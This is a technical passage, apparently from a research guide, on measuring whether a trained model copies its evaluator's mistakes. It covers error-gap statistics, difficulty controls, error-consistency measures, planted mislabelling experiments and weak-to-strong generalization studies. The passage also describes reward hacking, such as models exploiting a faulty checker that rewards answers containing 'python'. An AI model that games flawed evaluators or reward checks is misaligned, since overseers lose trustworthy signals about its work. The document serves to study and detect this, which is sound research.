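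2. Average the scores separately for the evaluator's mistakes and for the other items. The averages here are 50/200 = 0.25 and −16/800 = −0.02.
3. Subtract one average from the other. The result is 0.27, the same 27 points as before.
4. Divide the variance of the scores in each group by the number of items in it, add the two results and take the square root. This gives a standard error of about 3.7 points.

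The 95% interval for the change then runs from about 20 to 34 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would have increased the margin of error from 7.2 points to 9.3.

This calculation assumes that the items are independent, but they often aren't. Several questions may concern the same program, or one question may appear in several wordings. In Miller's example, MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, allowing for the repeated questions made the standard error of one model's score 1.88 times as large. The same factor would widen the interval in the invented example to about 13 to 41 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the factor was about 3. One remedy is to resample each question together with all its wordings, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. The same study runs a null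 test on two samples from one unchanged model. A null test of the gap should find a change near zero, and any clear departure would point to a fault in the procedure.

None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. To estimate that variation, an experimenter needs to train several times with different random seeds, and should report how much the change in the gap varies between runs.

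### How many items the test needs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of size δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the change in the gap, the variance has a part from each group of items. If the evaluator is right four times as often as it is wrong, the number of evaluator mistakes needed is

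n_wrong = 7.85 × (v_wrong + v_right/4) / δ²

where v_wrong and v_right are the variances of the item scores from the steps above. The invented data give about 0.25 and 0.075. Detecting a 10-point change therefore takes about 211 evaluator mistakes and 844 other items, or 1,055 in all. Detecting a 5-point change takes four times as many.

The test's precision depends mainly on the number of evaluator mistakes. In the example, the items the evaluator misjudged contribute about 93% of the squared standard error. Adding 800 more items that the evaluator judges correctly would reduce the margin from 7.2 to 7.0 points, while adding 200 more mistakes would reduce it to 5.2. If the evaluator erred on only 5% of items, the test would still need about 200 mistakes, and so about 4,000 items. Finding those mistakes takes fewer items if they are chosen from a suspected blind spot.

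Averaging several answers to each question also reduces the variance of a model's score. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, using two answers per question instead of one reduced the variance by a third, and using four reduced it by half. If the model answers immediately, the experimenter can instead use the probability it gives the correct answer, which removes the noise from sampling answers. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are), because this changes the behaviour being measured.

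### Why yes/no questions hide a match

After training, the example model gives 90 wrong answers on programs the evaluator misjudged, and all 90 match the evaluator's verdict. The match adds no evidence beyond the wrong answers themselves. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the model and the evaluator must agree whenever both are wrong. A model that had forgotten how to judge these programs could produce the same 90 answers as one that had learned to predict the evaluator.

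When a question has more than two answer options, two wrong answers can differ. If one of k options is correct, and the model and the evaluator each choose at random among the wrong ones, their answers will match with probability 1/(k − 1). Suppose the invented questions had four options, making this probability one third, and the model again gave 90 wrong answers to questions the evaluator got wrong. Random choice would produce about 30 matches on average, and between about 21 and 39 in 95% of cases. If 75 of the 90 matched, the model would be reproducing the evaluator's particular mistakes, not merely failing on the same questions.

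However, wrong options are rarely equally tempting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models both answered a four-option exam question wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average. The 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At the 60% rate, about 54 of the 90 answers would match without any imitation. An experimenter should therefore compare the match rate after training with the rate before training, or with the rate for a model that never trained on this evaluator.

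The experimenter can rewrite some yes/no questions to allow this comparison. For example, they can ask what a program returns for a given input instead of whether the program is correct. The options would include the true output, the output the evaluator expects, and outputs that other plausible faults would produce. The evaluator must also answer the rewritten question, because a verdict of "correct" does not always imply a particular output.

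### Shared difficulty

Hard questions are the main reason that unrelated mistakes overlap. Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make systems reliable by running several independently written programs and taking a vote on the results. In the best-known test, in 1986, the programmers had not copied each other, but their programs failed together significantly more often than expected if the failures were independent, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, a 2026 study of code written by language models, attributes these joint failures to ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and overlapping reasoning.

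An experimenter can remove the effect of difficulty by stratifying, which means computing the gap separately among items of similar difficulty. Suppose 600 of the invented questions are easy and 400 are hard, based on how often the model answered them correctly in separate samples before training. The evaluator got 50 of the easy questions and 150 of the hard ones wrong.

| Invented example | Model's errors, evaluator right | Model's errors, evaluator wrong | Gap |
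|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before training | 16 of 550 (2.9%) | 1 of 50 (2.0%) | −0.9 points |
| Hard, before training | 64 of 250 (25.6%) | 39 of 150 (26.0%) | 0.4 points |
| Easy, after training | 12 of 550 (2.2%) | 18 of 50 (36.0%) | 33.8 points |
| Hard, after training | 52 of 250 (20.8%) | 72 of 150 (48.0%) | 27.2 points |

The 10-point gap before training disappears within each difficulty level. It arose because three quarters of the evaluator's mistakes were on hard questions, while less than a third of the other items were hard. After training, a gap remains at both levels. The average of these two gaps, weighted by the number of evaluator mistakes at each level (50 and 150), is about 29 points, so difficulty accounts for about 8 of the original 37 points.

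Matching items by difficulty gives the same result. For each of the evaluator's 200 mistakes, the experimenter picks an item of similar difficulty that the evaluator got right. At the rates in the table, after training the model would make about 32 errors on the matched items, compared with 90 on the items the evaluator got wrong. Matching works better than using two broad difficulty groups when difficulty varies continuously, but it discards most of the items that the evaluator got right.

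A permutation test then shows how large a gap difficulty and chance alone could produce. The experimenter keeps the model's answers fixed, shuffles which items count as evaluator mistakes within each difficulty level, and recomputes the overall gap thousands of times. For the answers after training, the shuffled gap would average about 11 points and fall between about 6 and 17 points 95% of the time, far below the observed gap of 37 points.

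#### Measuring difficulty without using the evaluator

All of these corrections depend on a sound measure of difficulty, but developers often use a poor one, which is how often a model passes a task according to the same checker that supplies the reward. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what such pass rates measure by auditing SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks drawn from real software projects. In each task, a model must fix a reported problem, and hidden tests determine whether the fix earns a reward.

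Two families of language models judged every assertion (a single condition that a test checks) in the tests that a fix has to make pass, without seeing how often the task had been solved. When a model flagged an assertion as possibly rejecting a valid solution, it had to write such a solution and show that the tests rejected it. The researchers measured each task's difficulty by how many of a 9-billion-parameter model's eight attempts passed.

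In the researchers' sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The gap remained when they counted only errors that both model families confirmed (68% against 13%) and when they used human annotators' labels (61% against 21%). In one task, the tests checked for a requirement missing from the problem description, and adding it to the description raised the number of passing attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

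Using these pass rates to control for difficulty would partly control for the evaluator's mistakes. Many tasks would be in the "hard" group because the evaluator was wrong, which could hide a real effect or create a false one. Pass rates should therefore come from the ground truth. Even then, the bias differs by type of error. Wrong fixes that the tests accepted made up 26% of all passing fixes, and between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty, so apparent difficulty does little to help find them.

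Zhang and colleagues also used matching in a training experiment. They trained the model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks with the same spread of difficulty. Training on the audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two held-out benchmarks, compared with the original tasks. Dropping the never-solved tasks from the original set did not produce a similar gain, because those tasks had almost never influenced training, while tasks with faulty tests that the model sometimes solved still did. The effects are modest, since the scores from the three training runs on each set overlapped on both benchmarks. The researchers also could not separate the benefit of removing wrong labels from that of adding hard but solvable tasks.

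When the evaluators are human, the model's answers before training are a better basis for measuring difficulty than human error rates. Human error rates include the mistakes under study, so adjusting for them would remove part of the effect. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) measures difficulty by the error rate of a large group of exam takers, but it studies whether models fail where people fail, and a measure based on the models' own answers would make that question circular. A measure based on the model's answers can also overcorrect if it uses the same answers being analysed. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) adjusted for difficulty using the correctness of the same models' answers, and treats its adjusted result as a lower bound for this reason. Using separate samples from before training reduces the problem.

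### Correlated errors between language models

Language models often serve as evaluators, and they share many mistakes with other models even when neither has trained on the other's judgements. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the first, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

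Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether difficulty explains such overlap. Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used their disagreement to measure difficulty. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, but it fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs of similar difficulty. Difficulty, at least as human disagreement measures it, therefore explained little of the overlap.

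Because of these correlations, a gap after training is weak evidence on its own. When two models have equal error rates, the gap equals the correlation between their errors. If one of Kohli's models evaluated another, a typical pair would show a gap of about 39 points without any training, slightly more than the 37 points in the invented example. Controlling for difficulty would remove only a small part of this gap. Comparing the trained model with the same model before training separates existing overlap from overlap that the evaluator's verdicts produced.

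Choosing an evaluator from another company does not solve the problem of shared errors. In Kohli's study, errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than across them, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the errors of one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it did not fall. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

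#### Adjusting overlap for chance

Researchers often report overlap as a single score. The usual one is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced to compare image classifiers with people:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both parties are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share that independent errors would produce at the same accuracies. In the invented example, c_obs before training is 0.760 and c_exp is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.728, so κ is 0.12. After training, κ is 0.40. Adjusting for c_exp matters because two accurate parties often agree even when their errors are independent.

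*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) showed how to interpret κ as copying. Suppose a model copies the evaluator's answer with probability c and otherwise answers independently with error rate q. It will be wrong on c + (1 − c)q of the evaluator's mistakes and on (1 − c)q of the other items, so the gap between the two rates is c, the copying probability. The invented results after training match those of a model that copies 37% of its answers and gets 12.7% of the rest wrong. The same figures can arise when the model and the evaluator find the same items difficult, so the copying probability expresses the size of the gap but isn't evidence that the model copied.

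Unlike the gap, κ also depends on how far apart the two accuracies are. Klein and colleagues note that κ is always zero if exactly one party is perfect and cannot be high if the accuracies differ greatly. They recommend choosing items so that the reference party is right on half of them, in which case κ equals the copying probability. For this test, that means including as many evaluator mistakes as correct verdicts, which also makes good use of a limited number of items. κ was also noisy in their simulations, where the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items.

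Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ. Goel and colleagues addressed this with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which uses the same formula but changes both terms. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each answered at random according to its stated probabilities. Expected agreement becomes

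c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. On yes/no questions k − 1 is 1, so if the models give only an answer and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency. With several human evaluators per item, the share who chose each option could stand in for the evaluator's probabilities.

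Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. It barely changed with question difficulty, rising slightly on the hardest questions. They also found that, after controlling for accuracy, models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. An AI evaluator may therefore reward a similar model's mistakes even before that model has learned anything about the evaluator.

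#### Finding shared errors without correct answers

All of these measures require knowing the correct answers. Without those answers, pairs of contradictory statements can still reveal some shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* asks two models separately about a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If both models accept both statements, they have accepted the same falsehood, and an experimenter can count such cases without knowing which statement is false.

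The count is a minimum. Suppose two models jointly accept a false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The method detects those 6 but misses the other 4, where both models accepted only the false statement. On three of the study's datasets, between 8% and 37% of what pairs of models jointly accepted was false, but the method could establish only 2% to 11%. It is least useful against a model that has learned a consistent evaluator's mistakes, because neither would contradict itself.

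## Training on deliberately mislabelled subsets

An experimenter can't choose where a real evaluator makes mistakes, and the mislabelled items may be harder than the rest or differ in other ways. Planting the mistakes avoids much of this problem. The experimenter starts with correct labels, falsifies those on a chosen class of items, trains a model on the result, and then tests it on new items from inside and outside that class. If several runs have the same number of wrong labels and differ only in the rule for placing them, any difference in what the models learn comes from the pattern of the errors.

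### Four copies of one model

Suppose a training set has 10,000 correctly labelled programs, 1,500 of them longer than 60 lines. The experimenter swaps the labels "correct" and "faulty" on every long program. Three more copies of the model provide comparisons.

| Training copy | Wrong labels on the 1,500 long programs | Wrong labels on the 8,500 others | What the copy is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1,500 | 0 | Tests whether the model learns the pattern |
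| Random flips | About 225 | About 1,275 | Measures the harm from wrong labels in general |
| Correct labels | 0 | 0 | Measures the effect of further training |
| Class left out | No long programs in training | 0 | Measures the effect of never practising on long programs |

All four copies are tested on the same unseen, correctly labelled programs. If the first copy makes mistakes on long programs much more often than the other three, it has learned the planted pattern.

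The fourth copy matters because a model can do badly on a class without having seen any wrong labels. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct answers. The models improved on the test set overall, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

Reversed labels also provide some evidence of what the model knows. A model that couldn't judge long programs would have to guess, and would get between about 86 and 114 of 200 unseen ones wrong 95% of the time. A model that makes 150 errors must be detecting something that correlates with the true answer and then giving the opposite. A one-directional rule, such as labelling every long program correct, is closer to how real evaluators fail, but a model can follow it without judging the programs, so its errors are no evidence that it knows the true answers. Another option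 is to tie the errors to a person named in the prompt, as Mallen and colleagues did with their quirky models.

### Students that learn from weaker models

Burns and colleagues ran the founding experiments, mostly with errors that arose naturally. They trained small models from the GPT-4 family on correct labels for half of each dataset, used these models' predictions to label the other half, and then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. The largest models had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

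The tasks were 22 language datasets, which the researchers turned into yes/no questions, along with chess puzzles and reward modelling. In the reward modelling task, the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied by task:

- On the language datasets, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students.
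- On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.
- In reward modelling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

Some of the language questions may have appeared in the students' pretraining data, which would make the right answers easier to elicit. To test a case without this problem, the researchers used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to label photographs for student models pretrained on unlabelled images. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. The better student reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct labels, which gives a PGR of 41.5%.

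In the chess experiments, training on labels from very weak supervisors made some large students choose the best move less often than they had before.

#### Agreement where the supervisor is wrong

In all three tasks, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had picked up some of the supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues then measured agreement only on the items the supervisor got wrong, and found that larger students agreed with these errors less often than smaller students did. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit any labels it receives.

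They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when training data are limited. But larger models' greater knowledge may also contribute. On yes/no questions, this measure is the student's error rate on the items the supervisor got wrong, and larger models would make fewer errors there even if every model copied at the same rate. Comparing each student with a model of the same size trained on correct labels would separate the two effects.

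The trend may also not hold for human evaluators, because models pretrained on human writing may predict people's mistakes more easily than those of a smaller model.

#### Learning the errors late in training

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell. In reward modelling, the fall began before the student had seen all the training data once, so it must have come from learning how the supervisor tended to label rather than from memorizing individual examples.

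To measure how much performance was lost by stopping training at the wrong point, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to choose the best point, which a developer without those labels could not do. Stopping there raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, the gain was 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 points compared with stopping when the model agreed most with the supervisor's labels.

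After training on flawed labels, the models' activations still contained the right answers, and a simple probe could apparently read them more easily than before. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

#### A loss that lets the student disagree

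Ordinary training pulls the student towards the supervisor's label on every item. Burns and colleagues added a term, the auxiliary confidence loss, that pulls it towards its own current answer as well. The combined training target is

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a 0.2 probability that a program is correct, while the student's own prediction rounds to 1, meaning "correct". If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training pushes the student further towards its own answer. The researchers set α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, raising it gradually from zero over the first fifth of training. They chose the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as 1, because half of the items in their datasets were true.

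With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. The benefit of stopping training at the ideal moment also shrank, from 15 points to about 5. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with ordinary training.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Training with the confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimated that Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at these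 model sizes.

The loss reinforces whatever answer the student already favours. This helps if the student starts out leaning towards the truth, but once the student has learned a supervisor's rule, it would reinforce the false answers.

### The same error rate with different patterns

Burns and colleagues also planted errors in three sets of experiments. The first used SciQ, a set of science questions. The researchers took a mid-sized model's activations for each question, a long list of numbers, and trained simple linear classifiers on them to serve as supervisors and students. Each supervisor used only the first part of the list and the student used all of it, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The researchers trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples, then used them to label another 13,000 for the students.

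The researchers compared three kinds of labels:

- **Imitable errors.** The labels came straight from a supervisor. Students barely improved on their supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right.
- **Random errors.** The researchers flipped correct labels at random until their accuracy matched a supervisor's. Students became substantially more accurate than the labels they had learned from.
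- **Both.** The researchers took the labels of a supervisor that saw the first 300 numbers and added random flips. Students recovered to about that supervisor's accuracy, but not beyond it.

The most informative case mixed random flips with the supervisor's systematic errors in the same labels. Training averaged out the flips but kept the systematic errors. However, the classifiers were small and linear, and the researchers had built them to make imitation easy.

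#### Choosing which labels to flip

The second set of experiments used full language models and the language datasets. Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate as a weak model.

| Items with wrong labels | What the errors resemble |
|---|---|
| Those a weak model gets wrong | The natural mistakes of a less capable judge |
| Random items | Slips that follow no rule |
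| The longest items | A blind spot with a visible boundary |
| The shortest items | The same, at the other end |
| Those a strong model trained on correct labels is least sure about | Mistakes on hard questions |
| Those that strong model answers correctly with most confidence | Mistakes on questions the model could answer best |

PGR varied widely between these sets, so an evaluator's error rate is a poor predictor of what a student will learn from that evaluator. When the wrong labels were a weak model's errors, students often improved at first and later learned to reproduce the errors. They learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest items. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

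The last row of the table is the most relevant to a test of misreports, because the mislabelled items are ones that a model of the student's size has been shown to be able to learn correctly. The row above it is the least useful, because a student would tend to fail on those items anyway.

PGR alone can't show where a student's errors fall. Suppose the floor is 80% accuracy, because 20% of the training labels are wrong, and the ceiling is 95%. A student with 86% accuracy has a PGR of 0.4. It could be wrong on 14% of items both inside and outside the mislabelled class, or on half of the items inside the class and 5% of those outside. The two error rates from the previous section distinguish these cases.

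#### Putting the label in the prompt

In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation as easy as possible by ending every prompt with the weak model's opinion of the answer and a question asking for the student's own. The average PGR fell to 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its results varied greatly.

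This result is close to an upper limit on copying, because the student only had to read the supervisor's verdict and repeat it. In an ordinary setting, a student would have to work out which items the supervisor gets wrong. The experiment shows that a student's knowledge does not keep it from copying errors when copying is trivial, but it does not show how much a student would copy if it had to discover the errors.

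### When a student corrects its teacher

Training on a teacher's labels rewards the student for matching them, so a student that does better than its teacher must have failed to match some of the wrong labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a 2024 theory by Lang and colleagues in which the student surpasses its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes.

Suppose a teacher has mislabelled three of 20 programs, and the student has no usable way to tell the 20 apart, so it must treat them all alike. It disagrees with the teacher three times if it labels every program correctly and 17 times if it repeats the teacher's mistake on all of them, so the correct answers fit the flawed labels best. But if the three mislabelled programs are the only ones longer than 60 lines, and the student can represent length, it can match all 20 labels by getting those three wrong.

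Charikar and colleagues expressed a related idea as an inequality in 2024, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) restates as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is how much the trained student's answers still differ from the teacher's labels, and ε is a small allowance. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit is 0.08 and ε is 0.01, then the student's error is at most 0.13. The result relies on assumptions, such as the student being able to represent the true answers. Without them, disagreement with the teacher could equally mean the student has made new mistakes.

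Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out which part of a teacher's error the student takes on, for linear students and squared error. In the simplest case,

student's error = error it would have with correct labels + the part of the teacher's error it can represent

The rest of the teacher's error disappears in training. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the larger part of the teachers' error lies in a direction that the student can represent. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. The teacher's error carries over one-to-one into whatever the student has learned, and features missing from the teacher limit how well the student can do.

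This explains the SciQ results. No classifier of that size could represent thousands of random flips, so the flips averaged out, but the student could represent all of the supervisor's own errors, so it kept them.

#### Limits on copying

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier theories by their assumptions about what stops the student from copying the teacher. Some assume that the student has more capacity than the teacher. Others assume that it is trained with heavier or different regularization, meaning a penalty that favours simpler solutions, or that training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors.

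Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved three such results in simple models. A student can compensate for a teacher that had too little regularization. It can also do better if its regularization suits the true task more closely than the teacher's did. In the third case, the student learns easy features of the task from the teacher and relies on its own broader pretraining for hard features that the teacher can't capture. This case most resembles a language model that has already learned the answers. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues found that in reward modelling, extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points.

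EleutherAI describes learning from a weak teacher in Bayesian terms. The labels provide more evidence for the teacher's habits than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger inclination towards the truth. A rough calculation shows how long that inclination could last. Suppose an ideal learner considers two hypotheses:

1. The labels are true, apart from random slips on 10% of items.
2. The labels follow a specific rule that predicts every one of them, including the wrong ones.

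The learner starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the first hypothesis, which is about 20 bits, where each bit doubles the odds. If the rule is right and 10% of the labels are wrong, each label shifts the odds towards the rule by 0.47 bits on average, so the odds would be even after about 43 labels. If 1% of the labels were wrong, it would take about 250.

Real models do not update this way, and they have to find the rule before they can favour it. Still, the calculation shows why prior knowledge delays copying but does not prevent it. Burns and colleagues likewise expect that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels would end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. But if the errors are random, no rule predicts them in advance, so more data keep supporting the truth.

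Li and Cai also proved that unlabelled data cannot always show whether a student is better than its teacher. They built two situations that are identical in everything an experimenter can observe without correct labels. A student trained on the first of two teachers does better than that teacher in one situation and worse in the other. Even a planted-error experiment with a fully known rule therefore needs a trusted set (items with checked labels) for testing.

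### Later experiments with systematic label errors

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and systematic label errors at a fixed error rate. Laya, their language model of about 395 million parameters, reads a message and picks from a list of options, such as the departments that could handle it. They trained it on 2,818 examples written and labelled by a larger model, and tested it on 1,065 others. For the systematic errors, they replaced the right answer with the wrong option that trained models most often confused with it.

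| Training labels | Accuracy | Change from clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | |
| 10% wrong at random | 86.7% | −0.2 points |
| 20% wrong at random | 83.5% | −3.4 points |
| 40% wrong at random | 78.1% | −8.7 points |
| 20% wrong, always the most confusable option | 79.4% | −7.4 points |

At the same 20% error rate, the systematic errors hurt performance more than twice as much as the random ones, even though four out of five labels for each kind of message were still right. A learner with unlimited data would have ignored both kinds of error, but with fewer than 3,000 examples, a consistent minority of wrong labels did considerable damage.

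The comparison has several weaknesses. Each noisy result comes from a single run. The researchers also chose the confusable options using the test items, which may have exaggerated the difference. Unlike the random errors, the systematic ones always went to the same wrong option, and that option was plausible. Mapping each label to a fixed but arbitrary wrong option would show which of these two properties mattered.

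#### How consistent the rule is

In reinforcement learning, a wrong reward can affect a model only if the model already produces the rewarded answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments depended on how often the model initially used the rewarded feature, multiplied by how much using it raised the reward.

Egashira and colleagues varied how reliably the faulty checker accepted answers containing "python". When it accepted them every time, the model's arithmetic collapsed. At 80%, training slowed substantially but did not fully collapse, and one model began to collapse and then partly recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the rule and learned almost as well as with a clean checker. The checker always rewarded correct sums, so doing the arithmetic earned more than including "python", which worked only some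 of the time.

However, random errors can also harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions. With 40% reversed, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% reversed. A model's poor result after training on systematic errors is therefore weak evidence that the pattern of errors caused it, unless the same model has also been trained on random errors.

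#### Errors from language models and people

Many developers now use language models to label training data, which gives researchers natural systematic errors to study. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined models that mark names of people, places and other entities in text. It compared the mistakes of a model trained on a language model's labels with the mistakes the labelling model made on the test set.

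| The trained model's mistake | Share that fell where the labelling model had also erred |
|---|---|
| Marked only part of a name, or too much text | 81.1% |
| Missed a name | 78.9% |
| Marked something that was not a name | 63.4% |
| Gave a name the wrong type | 55.1% |

The trained model seems to have learned some kinds of error from the labels more than others. But without a copy trained on correct labels, we can't tell from these shares whether the model learned the errors or made them because the same questions are hard for both it and the evaluators.

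*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) cites *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) as evidence that models can imitate mistakes a person would make. The results are weaker evidence for this than the citation suggests. The training answers came from educational websites, but language models had extracted and rewritten them, and roughly half were wrong. After training on 50,000 of these answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 37.4% to 20.2%. Training the model instead on answers that GPT-4o had judged correct gave an average score of 38.2%.

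No rule connected the wrong answers, and there was no comparison run with random errors. Some of the harm also came from something other than wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's score fell from 85.4% to 59.5% with the unchecked answers and to 70.8% with the checked ones. More than half of the drop therefore occurred even when the answers were mostly correct. The experiment shows that bad answers can greatly reduce a model's performance, but not that the model learned a human blind spot.

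*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) uses errors closer to human ones, because some of its training data came from people working under time limits. Its models learned to imitate errors in unreliable training examples. Correcting the examples and retraining worked better than direct preference optimization, a common method that trains the model further on comparisons between answers. Direct preference optimization did worse partly because it needed a large penalty on changes to the model, which also kept the model from unlearning the errors.

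*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and unlabelled data with systematic biases, and proposes another remedy. After the usual training, the student trains again on the items where it is most confident, with a loss function that tolerates wrong labels. This could fail in a blind spot that the student has already learned, since it may be confident there too.

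### Choosing the errors and the checkpoints

The share of wrong labels can be measured over the whole training set or within the chosen class. The overall share sets the floor for PGR, and it should be similar to the real evaluator's error rate if the experimenter wants to predict that evaluator's effect. The share within the class determines whether the false answer is the best prediction there. If 15% of all labels are wrong, they could cover all of a class that makes up 15% of the training set, or half of a class that makes up 30%. The false answer would be the best prediction only in the first case.

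A first experiment should therefore mislabel the entire class, because that rewards copying the errors most. If the model copies them, further runs at 80% and 50% show how consistent an evaluator has to be before the model follows it. If it doesn't copy them even at 100%, runs at lower percentages are unlikely to be informative.

How easily the model can learn the mislabelling rule matters as much as the share of items mislabelled. An experimenter can measure this by training a separate classifier to predict which labels are wrong. Its AUROC on new items should be near 0.5 if the labels were flipped at random and close to 1 if they were flipped according to length. A good series of experiments includes an obvious rule, such as length, and a subtler one based on content, such as programs that fail only on large inputs. If a model copies only the obvious rule, it might still learn the subtler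 one with more data. It is best to avoid rules that select hard items, or at least to match those items for difficulty with items outside the mislabelled class.

#### Matching the random control

The random-flip copy should differ from the rule copy only in where the wrong labels fall. Three details can spoil the comparison.

The control should keep the same wrong labels throughout training. Zhang notes that one robustness study chose new labels to flip at random on every pass through the data. Errors that change on each pass average out more easily than the fixed errors in a real test suite.

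The direction of the errors also has to match. If the rule only turns "faulty" into "correct", the random flips should do the same. Otherwise, the two copies will learn different overall rates of saying "correct". This matters even more with the confidence loss, because its threshold depends on the expected share of true items.

Finally, each kind of training needs more than one run, because the random seed alone can change a model's answers. In Khan and Misri's study, two models trained on the same clean data with different random seeds gave different answers to 9.5% of test items. The run with 20% random errors differed from a clean model on 10.9%, only slightly more, and the run with systematic errors differed on 13.9%.

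#### Testing during training

Since a student model can improve first and learn the errors later, a single test at the end may miss most of what happened. The experimenter should save the model at regular intervals, including several times during the first pass through the data, and measure each saved version's error rates inside and outside the mislabelled class. If the model learns the planted rule, errors inside the class should rise while errors outside it stay level or fall. If both rise, general damage from training is more likely.

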